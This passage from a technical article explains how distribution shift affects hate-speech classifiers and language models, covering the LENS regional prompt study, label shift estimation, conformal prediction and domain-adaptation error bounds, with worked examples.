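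The 18% figure therefore describes a hypothetical population that sends the target users' posts but judges them by the source users' norm. Collecting more source labels makes the figure more precise without correcting this mismatch. A developer can't detect the mismatch from the weights or the effective sample size, because both depend only on the inputs. Similarly, if a developer reweighted posts labeled by Americans to match the topics Singaporeans write about, the labels would still reflect American norms.

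Reweighting can even do harm, as it does with the filter that can flag only one kind of post. Trained on unweighted source labels, the filter flags insults and errs on 13% of target posts under the new norm. Trained on reweighted labels, it flags jokes and errs on 51%. The weights give jokes the most influence because target users post so many of them, but those users reject the source labels for jokes. This combination is plausible, since people who post a lot of sarcastic jokes probably mind them less.

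### LENS: prompts from different regions and users

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied how much real prompts vary and how that affects a model's performance. Their framework, LENS, uses conversations from WildChat, a public dataset. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to share their chats. They collected about a million conversations between April 2023 and May 2024 and estimated each user's location from the IP address.

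Seegmiller and Preum kept about 479,000 distinct English opening prompts, each with OpenAI's reply, and divided them in three ways:

- By time, into 12 periods. A model trained on earlier prompts faced prompts from a later period.
- By user group, according to how early people started using the service and how many prompts they sent per day.
- By region: California, Massachusetts, Michigan, New York, Pennsylvania, Paris, Moscow, Krasnodar Krai in southern Russia, and Tokyo.

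This produced 192 settings, each pairing a set of training prompts with a different set of test prompts. The researchers fine-tuned three base models (Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B) on each of the 27 distinct training sets to imitate OpenAI's replies, producing 81 models. In each setting, they also trained a "local" model on prompts from the same period, group or region as the test prompts. Both models answered the same 100 test prompts, and GPT-4o chose the better answer or declared a tie. This gave 57,600 comparisons across the three base models.

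LENS uses several statistics to measure how far the prompts had shifted, and of these, MAUVE separates the settings best. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) designed MAUVE to compare machine-written text with human text. A language model converts each text into a list of numbers, and a clustering algorithm uses these lists to sort the texts from both collections into groups. Two histograms then show how each collection is spread over the groups.

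MAUVE compares each histogram with blends of the two, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. It uses blends because the divergence between the original histograms could be infinite if some group contained texts from only one collection. Varying the proportions of the blend traces a curve, and MAUVE is the area under it. It equals 1 for identical distributions and approaches 0 as they separate. The formula includes an adjustable scaling constant, so a score of 0.05 doesn't mean that 5% of the prompts overlap.

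| How the prompts differ | Settings | Average MAUVE | Loses to local model | Beats local model | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Region | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |
| Random split | 72 pairs of samples | 0.96 | – | – | – |

(The published rates add up to 97 or 98%.)

In LENS, a model trained on another region's prompts lost to the local model 88% of the time and won 1%. Prompts from two regions also differed far more than two random samples of the same size did. With so little overlap, reweighting one region's prompts to resemble another's would probably leave a tiny effective sample, though LENS did not try reweighting.

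Loss rates don't closely follow prompt similarity as measured by MAUVE. User groups had the most similar prompts of the three divisions, yet their models lost almost as often as those from other regions. Prompts from Tokyo and California were unusually similar, with a MAUVE of 0.54, which matches the average for the division by time. The model trained on Tokyo prompts still lost 77% of its comparisons on Californian ones.

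Regional culture is unlikely to explain most of these losses. Twenty of the 72 regional settings pair two American states, and the standard deviation of the loss rate across regions is only five percentage points. This implies that models from one American state lost at least 80% of the time, on average, in another. Better training data in one region cannot explain the losses either, because every pair of regions was tested in both directions, and better data would have produced wins in one direction to match the losses in the other.

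### What else could explain the losses

A few very active users may account for much of the difference. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) found that 34% of WildChat's English conversations ask for fiction, and that 2% of the people who asked for it produced more than 80% of those conversations. Counting only one conversation per user reduced fiction's share to 7.1%. One person began nearly the same story thousands of times. Among the ten most active fiction users, 85% of prompts were repeats or near-repeats.

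Seegmiller and Preum removed identical prompts and toxic conversations, and kept the local model's training data separate from the test prompts. But a prompt with a few words changed still counts as distinct, so a local model may have been trained on close copies of the test prompts, paired with OpenAI's replies. The published examples of test or training prompts also suggest this. Both from Massachusetts ask for a "vividly detailed" story, and both from Pennsylvania ask for a script about American college sport. These similarities look more like the habits of one or two people than of a state.

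This would also explain why models separated by user group lose so heavily even though the groups' prompts are similar, because a person's near-identical prompts all stay in the same group. Models separated by time lose less, perhaps because their training data share many months and users with the local model's. This explanation is untested, and a fair test would keep anyone's prompts from appearing in both the local model's training data and the test set.

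WildChat also differs from ordinary use. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared a later, larger version of it with the conversations of about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Even among people who used each service on ten days or fewer, creative writing made up 21.6% of conversations in WildChat and 3.5% in Copilot. WildChat's users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users. None of the nine LENS regions is in India, Latin America or Africa.

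The regional comparison also picks up differences in language. One of the Paris prompts in the supposedly English data is in French, and the researchers suspect that dialects and second-language English explain part of the regional gap. MAUVE is sensitive to both language and topic, so the 0.05 doesn't measure how much people in two regions differ in what they ask for.

The models had only 7 to 14 billion parameters, and each learned to follow instructions from at most 10,000 prompts. The 14-billion-parameter model lost about as often across regions as the smaller ones, but commercial assistants are far larger and learn from many populations at once. The loss rate also doesn't measure how much worse the losing answers were. A model that lost 88% of comparisons could have given either slightly worse or useless answers in those cases.

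OpenAI's models wrote every training reply in LENS. The study's most important limit for understanding a change in norms is that GPT-4o also judged every comparison under the same instructions, whether the prompt came from Paris or Michigan. This single standard makes LENS a study of covariate shift almost by design. GPT-4o is not a neutral substitute for local users. Its labels for hateful memes matched the American panel's better than the Indian panel's. Some people in Tokyo may prefer the answer that GPT-4o rejected. Researchers would need people in each region to judge the same pairs of answers to learn how often that happens.

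## When labels become more or less common: label shift and its correction

Correcting for covariate shift can require a different weight for every kind of input. Label shift needs only one weight per label, because the distribution of posts within each label stays the same and only the labels' frequencies change. The weight for label y is q(y)/p(y), its frequency in the target population divided by its frequency in the source population. But the developer can't measure q(y) directly, because they have no labels from the target population.

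*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a model trained to recognise pneumonia from chest X-rays when 0.1% of patients had it. The following January, the model predicts pneumonia in 5% of patients. The model is the same, so the X-rays must have changed. But 5% is probably not the true rate, because some of the model's diagnoses are wrong, and it will tend to miss doubtful cases because pneumonia was rare in its training data. The paper's method, black box shift estimation (BBSE), infers the true rate using the model's error rates. Epidemiologists published a forerunner of this method in 1966.

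### Estimating the new label frequencies

BBSE has four steps, which the platform with three kinds of post can illustrate. Its classifier flags insults and jokes but not ordinary remarks.

1. Measure the classifier's error rates on labelled source posts. Of every 100 posts, 35 are hateful and the classifier flags 32 of them, or 91.4%. It also flags 8 of the other 65, or 12.3%.
2. Run the classifier on unlabelled target posts and record how many it flags. Here the flag rate is 59.8%.
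3. Find the share of hateful posts, h, that would produce this flag rate. The equation is 0.598 = 0.914h + 0.123(1 − h), so h = (0.598 − 0.123) / (0.914 − 0.123) = 0.60.
4. Calculate the weights and correct the classifier with them. Hateful posts get a weight of 0.60/0.35 = 1.71, and other posts get 0.40/0.65 = 0.62.

The third step assumes that the classifier still flags 91.4% of hateful posts. Label shift guarantees this, because the classifier's output depends only on the post, and hateful posts are the same sort of posts as before. With ŷ for the classifier's output, the general equation is

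q(ŷ) = sum over y of p(ŷ|y) q(y)

Each possible output gives one such equation, so k labels give k equations with k unknowns. In matrix form, μ = Cw, where μ is the vector of the classifier's output rates on target inputs and w is the vector of unknown weights. C is the confusion matrix, which records how often each output occurs together with each true label in the source data. The solution is w = C⁻¹μ.

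Lipton and colleagues state three conditions:

- P(X|Y) is the same in both populations.
- Every label that occurs in the target population also occurs in the source data. If the new users need a category that the source annotators never used, no weight can represent it.
- The confusion matrix is invertible. With two labels, this means that the classifier flags hateful posts at a different rate from other posts.

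The classifier doesn't have to be accurate. A biased model will do if its error rates are known and differ between labels.

A developer can use the weights to retrain the classifier on the source data, or apply Bayes' rule to its existing outputs. Applying Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of "hateful" by 1.71/0.62 = 2.8 for every post. The probability for jokes rises from 0.70 to 0.87, so the best rule doesn't change. If hateful posts instead fell to 15%, the flag rate would drop to 24% and BBSE would recover the 15%. The corrected probability for jokes would be 0.43, so the classifier should stop flagging them, which reduces its error from 11.7% to 9.9%. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) warns that retraining with weights may work poorly for very large neural networks, a problem the Bayes correction avoids.

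### Noise and regularised weights

The calculation divides by 0.791, the difference between the two flag rates. An error of one percentage point in the measured flag rate therefore moves the estimate by about 1.3 points. If a poor classifier flagged 55% of hateful posts and 45% of others, the same error would move the estimate by ten points. Lipton and colleagues prove a general version of this. With n labelled source examples, m unlabelled target examples and k labels, the squared error of the weights is, with high probability, at most a constant times

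(1/σ²) × (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m)

Here σ is the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix, and σ is close to zero when the classifier can barely distinguish between some labels. The term ‖w‖² grows with the size of the shift.

Noise can also produce impossible estimates. A flag rate of 11% would imply that −1.7% of posts are hateful. Lipton and colleagues replace negative weights with zero, since training with them would reward the classifier for mistakes. If the flag rate in a large sample is clearly below 12.3% or above 91.4%, noise is an unlikely explanation. No mixture of the old hateful and harmless posts could produce such a rate, so the label shift assumption must be wrong.

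A regularised variant makes the weights more stable but adds some bias. In *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019) estimate how far each weight departs from 1, with a penalty for large departures. They then apply only a fraction λ of the estimated change, with λ closer to zero when there are few target examples. On the platform, λ = 0.5 would turn the weight of 1.71 into 1.36, as if 47.5% of posts were hateful instead of 60%. In their experiments on images with few target examples, partial weights improved accuracy by at least 10% over both full weights and no weights. Because the method pulls the weights towards no shift, it is better suited to small samples than to a platform entering a very different market.

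Label frequencies may also keep changing after deployment. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees*, apply BBSE to each new batch of unlabelled inputs and update the model each time. They compare the updated model's total loss with the total loss from using the best possible model in each round. The expected excess loss grows no faster than V^(1/3) T^(2/3), where T is the number of rounds and V is the total change in label frequencies. If the frequencies settle, the average excess loss per round shrinks towards zero.

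### Maximum likelihood and calibration

BBSE uses only the classifier's final decision, so it treats an insult and a joke alike if the classifier gives them the same label. The maximum-likelihood method, which Saerens and colleagues introduced in 2002, uses the predicted probabilities. It starts from the source label frequencies and repeats two steps, which Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) describe in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*. The first step adjusts the probabilities for each target input using the current estimate of the label frequencies. The second averages the adjusted probabilities across the target inputs to get a new estimate.

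When label shift brings the share of hateful posts to 60%, the platform's target posts are 32% insults, 28% jokes and 40% ordinary remarks. The estimate of the hateful share starts at 35%, rises to 50%, 56% and then 59%, and converges on 60%.

This works only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that, for example, 70% of the posts it gives a probability of 0.7 are hateful. An extremely overconfident classifier might give every flagged post a probability of 1 and every other post a probability of 0. The maximum-likelihood estimate would then equal the flag rate, which is 40% in the source population, although only 35% of posts there are hateful. BBSE would avoid this error because it corrects for the classifier's error rates.

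Garg and colleagues prove that calibration and an invertible confusion matrix together ensure that the maximum-likelihood estimate converges on the right weights. With a calibrated classifier, the estimate's mean squared error was two to ten times lower than BBSE's, depending on the size of the shift. They attribute the advantage to information that BBSE discards. Neural networks are often overconfident, so developers usually recalibrate them on held-out source data before using this method. Zhang and colleagues' method has a weaker requirement. It starts with the inputs on which the classifier is most confident and updates the label frequencies one input at a time, using only the most probable label for each. It beat the maximum-likelihood method on two standard image datasets.

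Calibration, like the confusion matrix, depends on whose labels the developer uses. If a model predicts a 0.7 probability that a person will object to certain jokes, it is perfectly calibrated for a source population in which seven people in ten object to them, but badly wrong for a population in which two in ten do.

### Confidence intervals for the weights

Most of these methods return a single estimate for each weight, without a margin of error. *Graph–Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (Kimura, 2025) instead calculates a range of plausible frequencies for each label and pools information across similar labels, so that estimates for rare labels are less erratic.

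In *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, Li, Han and Ma (2026) give the weights intervals that are valid for any sample size. They put a confidence interval around every entry of the confusion matrix and every output rate, then keep every set of non-negative weights compatible with some combination of values inside those intervals. These weights satisfy a set of linear inequalities, so linear programming can find the smallest and largest possible value of each. The resulting intervals are never wider than those from an earlier method, which solved the equations with intervals in place of numbers. With 500 labels the calculation takes under two seconds.

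If every rate measured on the platform could be off by one percentage point in either direction, the weight for hateful posts lies between 1.60 and 1.84. If exactly 35% of source posts are hateful, then between 56% and 64% of target posts are hateful.

### Prediction sets with guaranteed coverage

A classifier can also express its uncertainty by returning a set of labels, such as both "hateful" and "not hateful" for a joke. Conformal prediction builds these sets so that they contain the right label with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It scores how badly the true label fits each held-out example and finds a threshold that about 90% of these scores do not exceed. The set for a new input contains every label that scores no higher than the threshold. The guarantee requires new examples to come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, so label shift can break it.

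Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, restore the guarantee by weighting each held-out example according to its label. Coverage is then at least 90% if the true weights are known. With estimated weights, they prove this only in the limit of large samples. In *Conformal Prediction for Molecular Properties under Label Shift* (2026), unweighted prediction sets lost coverage, and weights from BBSE, the regularised variant or calibrated maximum likelihood restored it.

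Li and colleagues found that prediction sets based on estimated weights contained the true label too rarely with only 100 source and 100 target examples. They instead use the most cautious threshold given by any weights in a confidence region. If the region misses the true weights with probability at most δ, and the sets would otherwise fail with probability at most α, coverage is at least 1 − α − δ. Their experiments used α = 0.1 and δ = 1/5,000, which guarantees at least 89.98% coverage.

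Podkopaev and Ramdas also describe sets that need no weights. The developer sets a separate threshold for each label, so that the sets cover, say, 85% of hateful posts and 85% of other posts. Coverage is then at least 85% for any mix of the two. However, the sets are usually larger, and each label needs enough held-out examples of its own.

Li and colleagues tested their sets on images from self-driving cars, with Singapore as the source and Boston as the target. Even the true label weights gave less than 90% coverage there, and the label shift assumption probably does not hold between the two cities. The new sets still had more than 90% coverage because their allowance for sampling error compensated for some of the violation. That allowance shrinks as the samples grow, so a developer who collects more data can end up with worse coverage.

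### What BBSE reports when the norm changes

The table shows BBSE applied to five changes on the platform. In the last row, the target users are stricter, and the odds of a "hateful" label are 2.8 times higher for every kind of post.

| What changes | Flag rate | BBSE's estimate of hateful posts | True share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift to 60% hateful | 59.8% | 60% | 60% |
| Only the inputs (more jokes) | 60% | 60% | 46% |
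| Only the judgement of jokes | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| The inputs and the judgement of jokes | 60% | 60% | 21% |
| Only the norm, uniformly stricter | 40% | 35% | 44% |

When only the judgement of jokes changes, BBSE still estimates that 35% of posts are hateful, although the true share by the new users' standards is 25%. The flag rate is still 40%, and BBSE still uses the old rates, at which the classifier flags 91.4% of hateful posts and 12.3% of others. By the new users' standards, those rates are 88% and 24%. The maximum-likelihood estimate also stays at 35%, because the posts and their predicted probabilities haven't changed. With the same uncertainty of one percentage point in each rate, Li and colleagues' method gives a confidence interval of 31% to 39%, which excludes the true share. More data would narrow this interval around 35%.

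A change in norms that leaves the posts untouched always changes P(X|Y), even if it multiplies the odds for every post by the same factor, as in the last row. Label shift also multiplies the odds by one factor, but it changes the mix of posts as well. If hateful posts and other posts each look the same as before but their proportions change, the posts as a whole must look different.

Lipton and colleagues suggest checking the label shift assumption by reweighting the source inputs with the estimated weights and seeing whether they resemble the target inputs. This would detect the violation in the second row of the table, because a true label shift to 60% would produce 32% insults and 28% jokes, whereas the target has 10% and 50%. The check cannot detect a pure change in norms, because all the weights equal 1 and the inputs match perfectly.

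Prediction sets can fail in a similar way. Suppose the platform guarantees 85% coverage for each label. Sets containing only the classifier's verdict meet this target, since they cover 91.4% of hateful posts and 87.7% of others, and they still meet it under any label shift. After the change in how people judge jokes, the sets cover only 79% of posts overall and 76% of those that the new users consider harmless. If the target were 90%, the set for jokes would have to contain both labels, and no change in how people judge jokes could make it wrong. Larger sets therefore protect against a change of norm on posts that the source population already disagrees about, but not on posts that it agrees about. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows more generally that, without target labels, no rule can find the right threshold for every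 label under unrestricted shifts.

Label frequencies are even less informative in the preference data used to train AI assistants. The label records whether a person preferred the first or the second reply. If the developer shuffles the order of the replies, each label makes up half the data in every population. BBSE would then give both labels a weight of 1, even if the two populations had opposite preferences.

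### Does the label produce the input?

Pneumonia causes the signs on an X-ray, so an outbreak brings in more patients with the same signs, as label shift assumes. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, use "anticausal learning" for predicting a cause from its effect and "causal learning" for predicting an effect from its cause. The direction matters for any method that relies on unlabelled target data. *On Causality in Domain Adaptation and Semi-Supervised Learning* (2022) concludes that such data are useful in anticausal learning under certain conditions, but not in causal learning. If people judge posts after reading them, the post causes the label, and their standards can change without any change in the posts.

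Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, determine the causal direction by asking whether editing the image would have changed the label. The same photograph of a skin lesion can have both kinds of label. Editing it would not change a biopsy result, so the biopsy label is anticausal, but it could change a doctor's visual rating of the lesion as benign or suspicious, so that label is causal. When clinics apply different rating policies to the same images, Castro and colleagues see no clear solution without assumptions about how the policies differ. Someone may have to relabel part of the data.

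*Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen et al., 2021) applies the distinction to text. A reviewer's opinion of a product comes before the review and shapes its wording, so predicting the opinion from the review is anticausal. The intent behind a text is an anticausal label if the writer states it before writing, but a causal one if other people infer it from the finished text.

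Most moderation labels are causal by this standard. When readers hold a different norm, they apply the label "hateful" to different posts, which changes P(X|Y). On the platform, jokes make up 40% of the posts that source users consider hateful, but only 16% once users judge jokes differently.

Label shift is still a reasonable assumption for abuse in some situations, such as when developers rebalance their training sets. Hateful posts are rare on most platforms, so a developer might add more of them until they make up half the training data. If the developer selects posts by label alone, and the users share the annotators' norm, P(X|Y) is the same in training and in use, and BBSE can recover the true frequency of hateful posts. Searching for slurs, as Lee and colleagues did for part of their cross-country dataset, changes P(X|Y) because it selects posts by their wording.

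A platform may also attract more abuse of a familiar kind. An organised campaign, for instance, could bring in hostile users who write the same mixture of insults and jokes as earlier hostile users. If the label records the author's hostility, this is label shift. Raising the probability for jokes from 0.70 to 0.87 then makes sense, because more of the jokes now come from hostile people. If the label records readers' reactions and the readers' norm is unchanged, the probability stays at 0.70 and the campaign causes a covariate shift.

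The two descriptions are nearly the same for posts that almost everyone judges alike, such as explicit threats, because multiplying the odds by 2.8 raises a probability of 0.99 only to 0.996. They differ most for posts that divide readers, such as sarcastic jokes.

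## Error bounds when the judgement itself changes

Importance weighting assumes covariate shift, and black box shift estimation assumes label shift. Another line of theory needs neither assumption. It bounds how far the target error can exceed the source error when both the inputs and the norm may change. However, one term of the bound depends on how the target population judges posts, and unlabelled data do not contain that information.

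### Source error, input divergence and best joint error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known bound of this kind. Let H be the set of classifiers that the developer is choosing from. For every classifier h in H,

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½d + λ

- The source error is the rate at which h disagrees with source judges on source inputs.
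- The divergence d measures how different the two sets of inputs look to classifiers in H. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some share of source inputs and some share of target inputs, and d is twice the largest gap between these shares that any pair produces.
- The best joint error λ is the smallest sum of source error and target error that a single classifier in H can achieve.

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier with the lowest joint error. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on target inputs. By the definition of d, that rate is at most ½d higher than the rate at which they disagree on source inputs, which is at most the sum of their source errors. The source and target errors of h* sum to λ, which gives the bound.

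The theorem allows norms to differ, as long as one classifier performs reasonably well under both. If λ is large, no classifier in H performs well for both populations, and the paper concludes that training on source data alone cannot be expected to work. Its motivating example is a spam filter adapted for a new user, on the assumption that users mostly agree about what spam is.

On the platform with three kinds of post, suppose H contains every possible rule for flagging them. When only the judgement of jokes changes, the posts stay the same, so d is zero. The best joint classifier flags only insults, with errors of 19% in the source population and 9% in the target, so λ is 0.28. The bound is 0.11 + 0 + 0.28 = 0.39, well above the true error of 0.21. The bound is loose partly because λ includes the ordinary disagreement among judges twice. Even with no shift, λ would be 0.22 and the bound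 0.33, while the true error would be 0.11.

### The average disagreement between two norms

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, replace λ with a direct comparison of the two norms. Write f_S(x) for the probability that a source judge calls post x hateful, and f_T(x) for the same probability in the target population. Then

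target error of h ≤ source error of h + d′ + average of |f_S(x) − f_T(x)|

The average is over source or target inputs, whichever gives the smaller result. The term d′ is a divergence between inputs, much like ½d.

The proof is short. Let h(x) be 1 if the classifier flags post x and 0 if it does not, so that a target judge disagrees with the decision with probability |h(x) − f_T(x)|. By the triangle inequality,

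|h(x) − f_T(x)| ≤ |h(x) − f_S(x)| + |f_S(x) − f_T(x)|

Averaging over target inputs makes the left side the target error and the last term the disagreement between the norms. The middle term becomes the error h would have if source judges labelled the target's posts. This error exceeds the source error by at most d′. Moving from target to source inputs before applying the triangle inequality gives the version with the average over source inputs.

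When the norms change but the posts don't, the populations differ only about jokes, so the disagreement is 0.2 × |0.7 − 0.2| = 0.10. The bound is 0.11 + 0 + 0.10 = 0.21, which equals the true error.

| What changes | ½d or d′ | λ | Bound with λ | Disagreement | Bound with disagreement | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Only the inputs | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
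| Only the judgement of jokes | 0 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Both | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.43 |

The bound matches the true error exactly in the third row because the norm moved away from the classifier's decision to flag jokes. If the share of people who object to jokes had instead risen from 0.7 to 0.95, the true error would have fallen to 0.06, but the bound would have risen to 0.16, because it increases with any change of norm, even one that reduces the error. When only the inputs change, both bounds are far above the true error.

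An earlier theorem in the 2010 paper already contains the disagreement term, alongside a cruder divergence between inputs. Ben-David and colleagues then turned to the divergence because they expected the difference in labelling to be small. That expectation is reasonable for tagging parts of speech, one of their examples, but not for labelling posts that divide people.

The newer theorem also has a gap. Zhao and colleagues state it for any set H, but their proof compares classifiers with the norms themselves, so H has to include f_S and f_T. Suppose H contained only "flag everything" and "flag nothing". These two rules disagree on every post in any population, so the divergence would be zero. If only the inputs change, the disagreement between the norms is also zero, and the theorem would imply that "flag nothing" does no worse in the target population than in the source. But its error rises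 from 35% to 46%. The table avoids this problem by using a divergence that covers all sets of posts.

Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, object that the disagreement may not be well defined. If target users joke about a local law that no source post mentions, the source data do not determine f_S for those jokes, so the average over target posts could take many values. The average over source posts has the same problem if source users post things that target users never do. For norms, a developer can avoid this by showing the unfamiliar posts to source judges, as the CREHate study did.

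Chen and Xia's solution is to pair each source post with similar target posts and average the difference in judgement across the pairs. They choose the pairs by optimal transport, a method that rearranges one distribution into another with the least total movement. The resulting bound holds even if no post occurs in both populations, and they can estimate it from labelled samples of both. But their estimator compares one person's label with another's, so it also measures disagreement within each population. If it pairs only posts of the same kind, its estimate of the shift on the platform would be about 0.18 when the norms are identical (the true value is 0) and 0.22 after the judgement of jokes changes (the true value is 0.10). Chen and Xia prove an upper bound on this excess that grows with the noise in the labels, but that noise is large for contested posts.

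### Why unlabelled posts cannot measure the disagreement

A developer can estimate the divergence d without any labels by training a second classifier, as in importance weighting, to tell source posts from target posts. The estimate is zero if the classifier's error rates on the two samples add up to 1, which is no better than guessing, and 2, the maximum, if it makes no errors. When target users post more jokes, the best rule is to guess "target" for every joke and "source" for every other post. This is wrong for 20% of source posts and 50% of target posts, so d = 2 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.6, and half of that is the 0.30 in the table.

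The published theorem also adds an allowance for sampling error. At 95% confidence, even for classifiers that distinguish only three kinds of post, the allowance is about 0.32 with 10,000 unlabelled posts from each population and 0.04 with a million. It is very conservative, but it shrinks towards zero as the samples grow.

Collecting more unlabelled posts does not help estimate λ or the disagreement, because both depend on f_T. Redko and colleagues mark most of the bounds in their survey as containing a term that cannot be estimated from unlabelled data. *On the inductive biases of deep domain adaptation* (2021) notes that researchers expect λ to be small in well-posed problems. It might not be small when users' norms differ from those in the training data.

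No method can avoid this difficulty. There could be two possible target populations, A and B, that send identical posts. Members of each population agree with one another, but A and B give opposite labels to a share m of the posts. A developer has source labels and unlimited unlabelled target posts, but does not know which population the posts come from. The data look the same either way, so any method produces the same classifier for both. On every contested post, that classifier is right for one population and wrong for the other, so its error rates from contested posts, measured as shares of all posts, add up to m across the two populations. In at least one population, it therefore errs on at least m/2 of all posts. If the method makes random choices, the same is true of its expected errors.

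In CREHate, the majority labels from two countries differed on about 21% of posts, averaged over all pairs of countries. Without target labels, no method could therefore guarantee an error rate below about 10% on both countries' labels. This limit applies whether the disagreement came from different norms or from small annotator panels.

The argument also applies when members of a population disagree. On the platform, suppose A keeps the source norm, while B objects to jokes with probability 0.2. A classifier that flags jokes makes avoidable errors on 12% of B's posts, and one that doesn't flag them makes avoidable errors on 8% of A's. Flagging a random 40% of jokes makes the rate 4.8% for each. No method can bring the larger of the two rates below 4.8%, however much source data it has.

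Real populations with different norms seldom post identical things, and replies to a joke may show whether anyone took offence. A developer could use such clues, but would have to assume something about how posting habits relate to norms. The developer could instead collect some labels from the target population, and even a few would help to tell A from B.

### Impossibility theorems under covariate shift

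If the source data cover the contested posts, at least one of A and B must break the covariate shift assumption, because they cannot both share the source norm. This might suggest that adaptation is safe once a developer knows that the norm has not changed. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, prove otherwise. They examine three assumptions:

- covariate shift
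- a small divergence d between the inputs
- a small best joint error λ.

Covariate shift with either a small d or a small λ is not enough to guarantee success. Redko and colleagues state formally that, for either pair of assumptions, any method and any sample sizes, there is a case that satisfies both assumptions but in which the method errs on at least half of target inputs with probability at least one half. By the bound above, a small d and a small λ together are enough, even without covariate shift.

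One of the paper's examples places inputs at equally spaced points on a line. The odd-numbered points are source inputs with label 0, and the even-numbered points are target inputs with label 1. Each available classifier sets a threshold on the line and gives label 1 to everything to its left. Any stretch of the line contains nearly the same share of source and target inputs, so d is close to zero. Covariate shift also holds, because no input occurs in both populations, so none can receive two different judgements. Yet the best source classifier gives label 0 to everything and is wrong about almost every target input.

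This artificial example exposes a weakness in the definition of covariate shift. Most real posts are unique, and two populations could judge every joke differently and still satisfy the definition if no joke appeared word for word in both. *On the inductive biases of deep domain adaptation* says the covariate shift assumption is often meaningless for this reason, and notes that two standard digit datasets, one of house numbers and one of handwriting, have no images in common. When people say that two populations share a norm, they mean that both judge similar posts alike, but the definition does not include a measure of similarity.

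Requiring the two populations' inputs to overlap does not restore the guarantee. Ben-David and colleagues note that their examples still hold if every target input has a tiny probability of appearing in the source data, because the method would need an enormous sample to include them. Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* shows that the necessary sample can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under much stronger assumptions. In some settings, most of that sample can be unlabelled target inputs, so unlabelled data are useful when the two populations are known to share a labelling rule.

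### Adversarial training for invariant representations

Since exact posts rarely recur, many methods compare learned features instead of the posts themselves. An invariant representation is a set of features whose distribution is the same in the source and target populations. The usual way to learn one is adversarial training, which Ganin and colleagues introduced for neural networks in a method called DANN. It trains three parts together:

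1. A feature extractor turns each post into a list of numbers.
2. A classifier predicts the label from those numbers, using source labels.
3. A discriminator tries to tell from the same numbers whether the post came from the source or the target population.

Training adjusts the extractor so that the classifier does well and the discriminator does badly. Once the discriminator does no better than chance, the features no longer show which population a post came from. The method is thus meant to reduce the source error and the divergence, which are the first two terms of the bound that includes λ. But λ also depends on the features, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that aligning the two populations' features can lower the divergence while raising λ.

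In the extreme case, an extractor gives every post the same features, so the two populations match perfectly but the classifier cannot tell posts apart. That failure would show up as a high source error, but Zhao and colleagues construct a case in which the source error is zero, the alignment is perfect and the classifier is wrong about every target input.

In their example, each input is a single number. Source inputs are uniform on (−1, 0), with label 1 above −1/2 and label 0 below. Target inputs are uniform on (1, 2), with label 1 below 3/2 and label 0 above. A rule that gives label 1 to everything between −1/2 and 3/2, and label 0 to everything else, is right for both populations. λ is therefore zero, and in that sense the two populations could share a norm.

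Now let the extractor add 1 to every source input and subtract 1 from every target input. Both sets of features become uniform on (0, 1), so no discriminator can tell them apart. But label 1 now belongs to the upper half of the interval for source inputs and to the lower half for target inputs. Whatever label a classifier gives to a feature value, it is right for one population and wrong for the other, so

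source error + target error = 1

A classifier with no source error misclassifies every target input. The alignment has created a conditional shift and raised λ from 0 to 1.

An extractor that mapped each target input x to 2 − x instead of x − 1 would have worked. The target features would still be uniform on (0, 1), but label 1 would belong to the upper half in both populations, so one classifier would make no errors in either. The two extractors have the same source error and perfect alignment, so only target labels could show which is right. In moderation, the wrong choice might match one population's friendly teasing with the other's insults because the two are about equally common.

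Alignment can fail even when neither the judgements nor the label frequencies change, according to *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* (2021). If only the norm changes on the platform, there is nothing to align, because the kinds of post already have the same distribution in both populations. The discriminator can only guess from the start, and adversarial training leaves the target error at 21%. If posting habits also differ, alignment may do harm by removing features that reveal the population, such as dialect, which a model would need to judge each population's posts by that population's norm.

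### A lower bound from differing label frequencies

The failure on (−1, 0) and (1, 2) depends on an unlucky choice of extractor. Zhao and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to every extractor when the label frequencies differ:

source error + target error ≥ ½ (d_JS(Y) − d_JS(Z))²

Here d_JS is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. d_JS(Y) compares the label frequencies of the two populations and d_JS(Z) compares their features. The bound applies when d_JS(Y) is at least as large as d_JS(Z).

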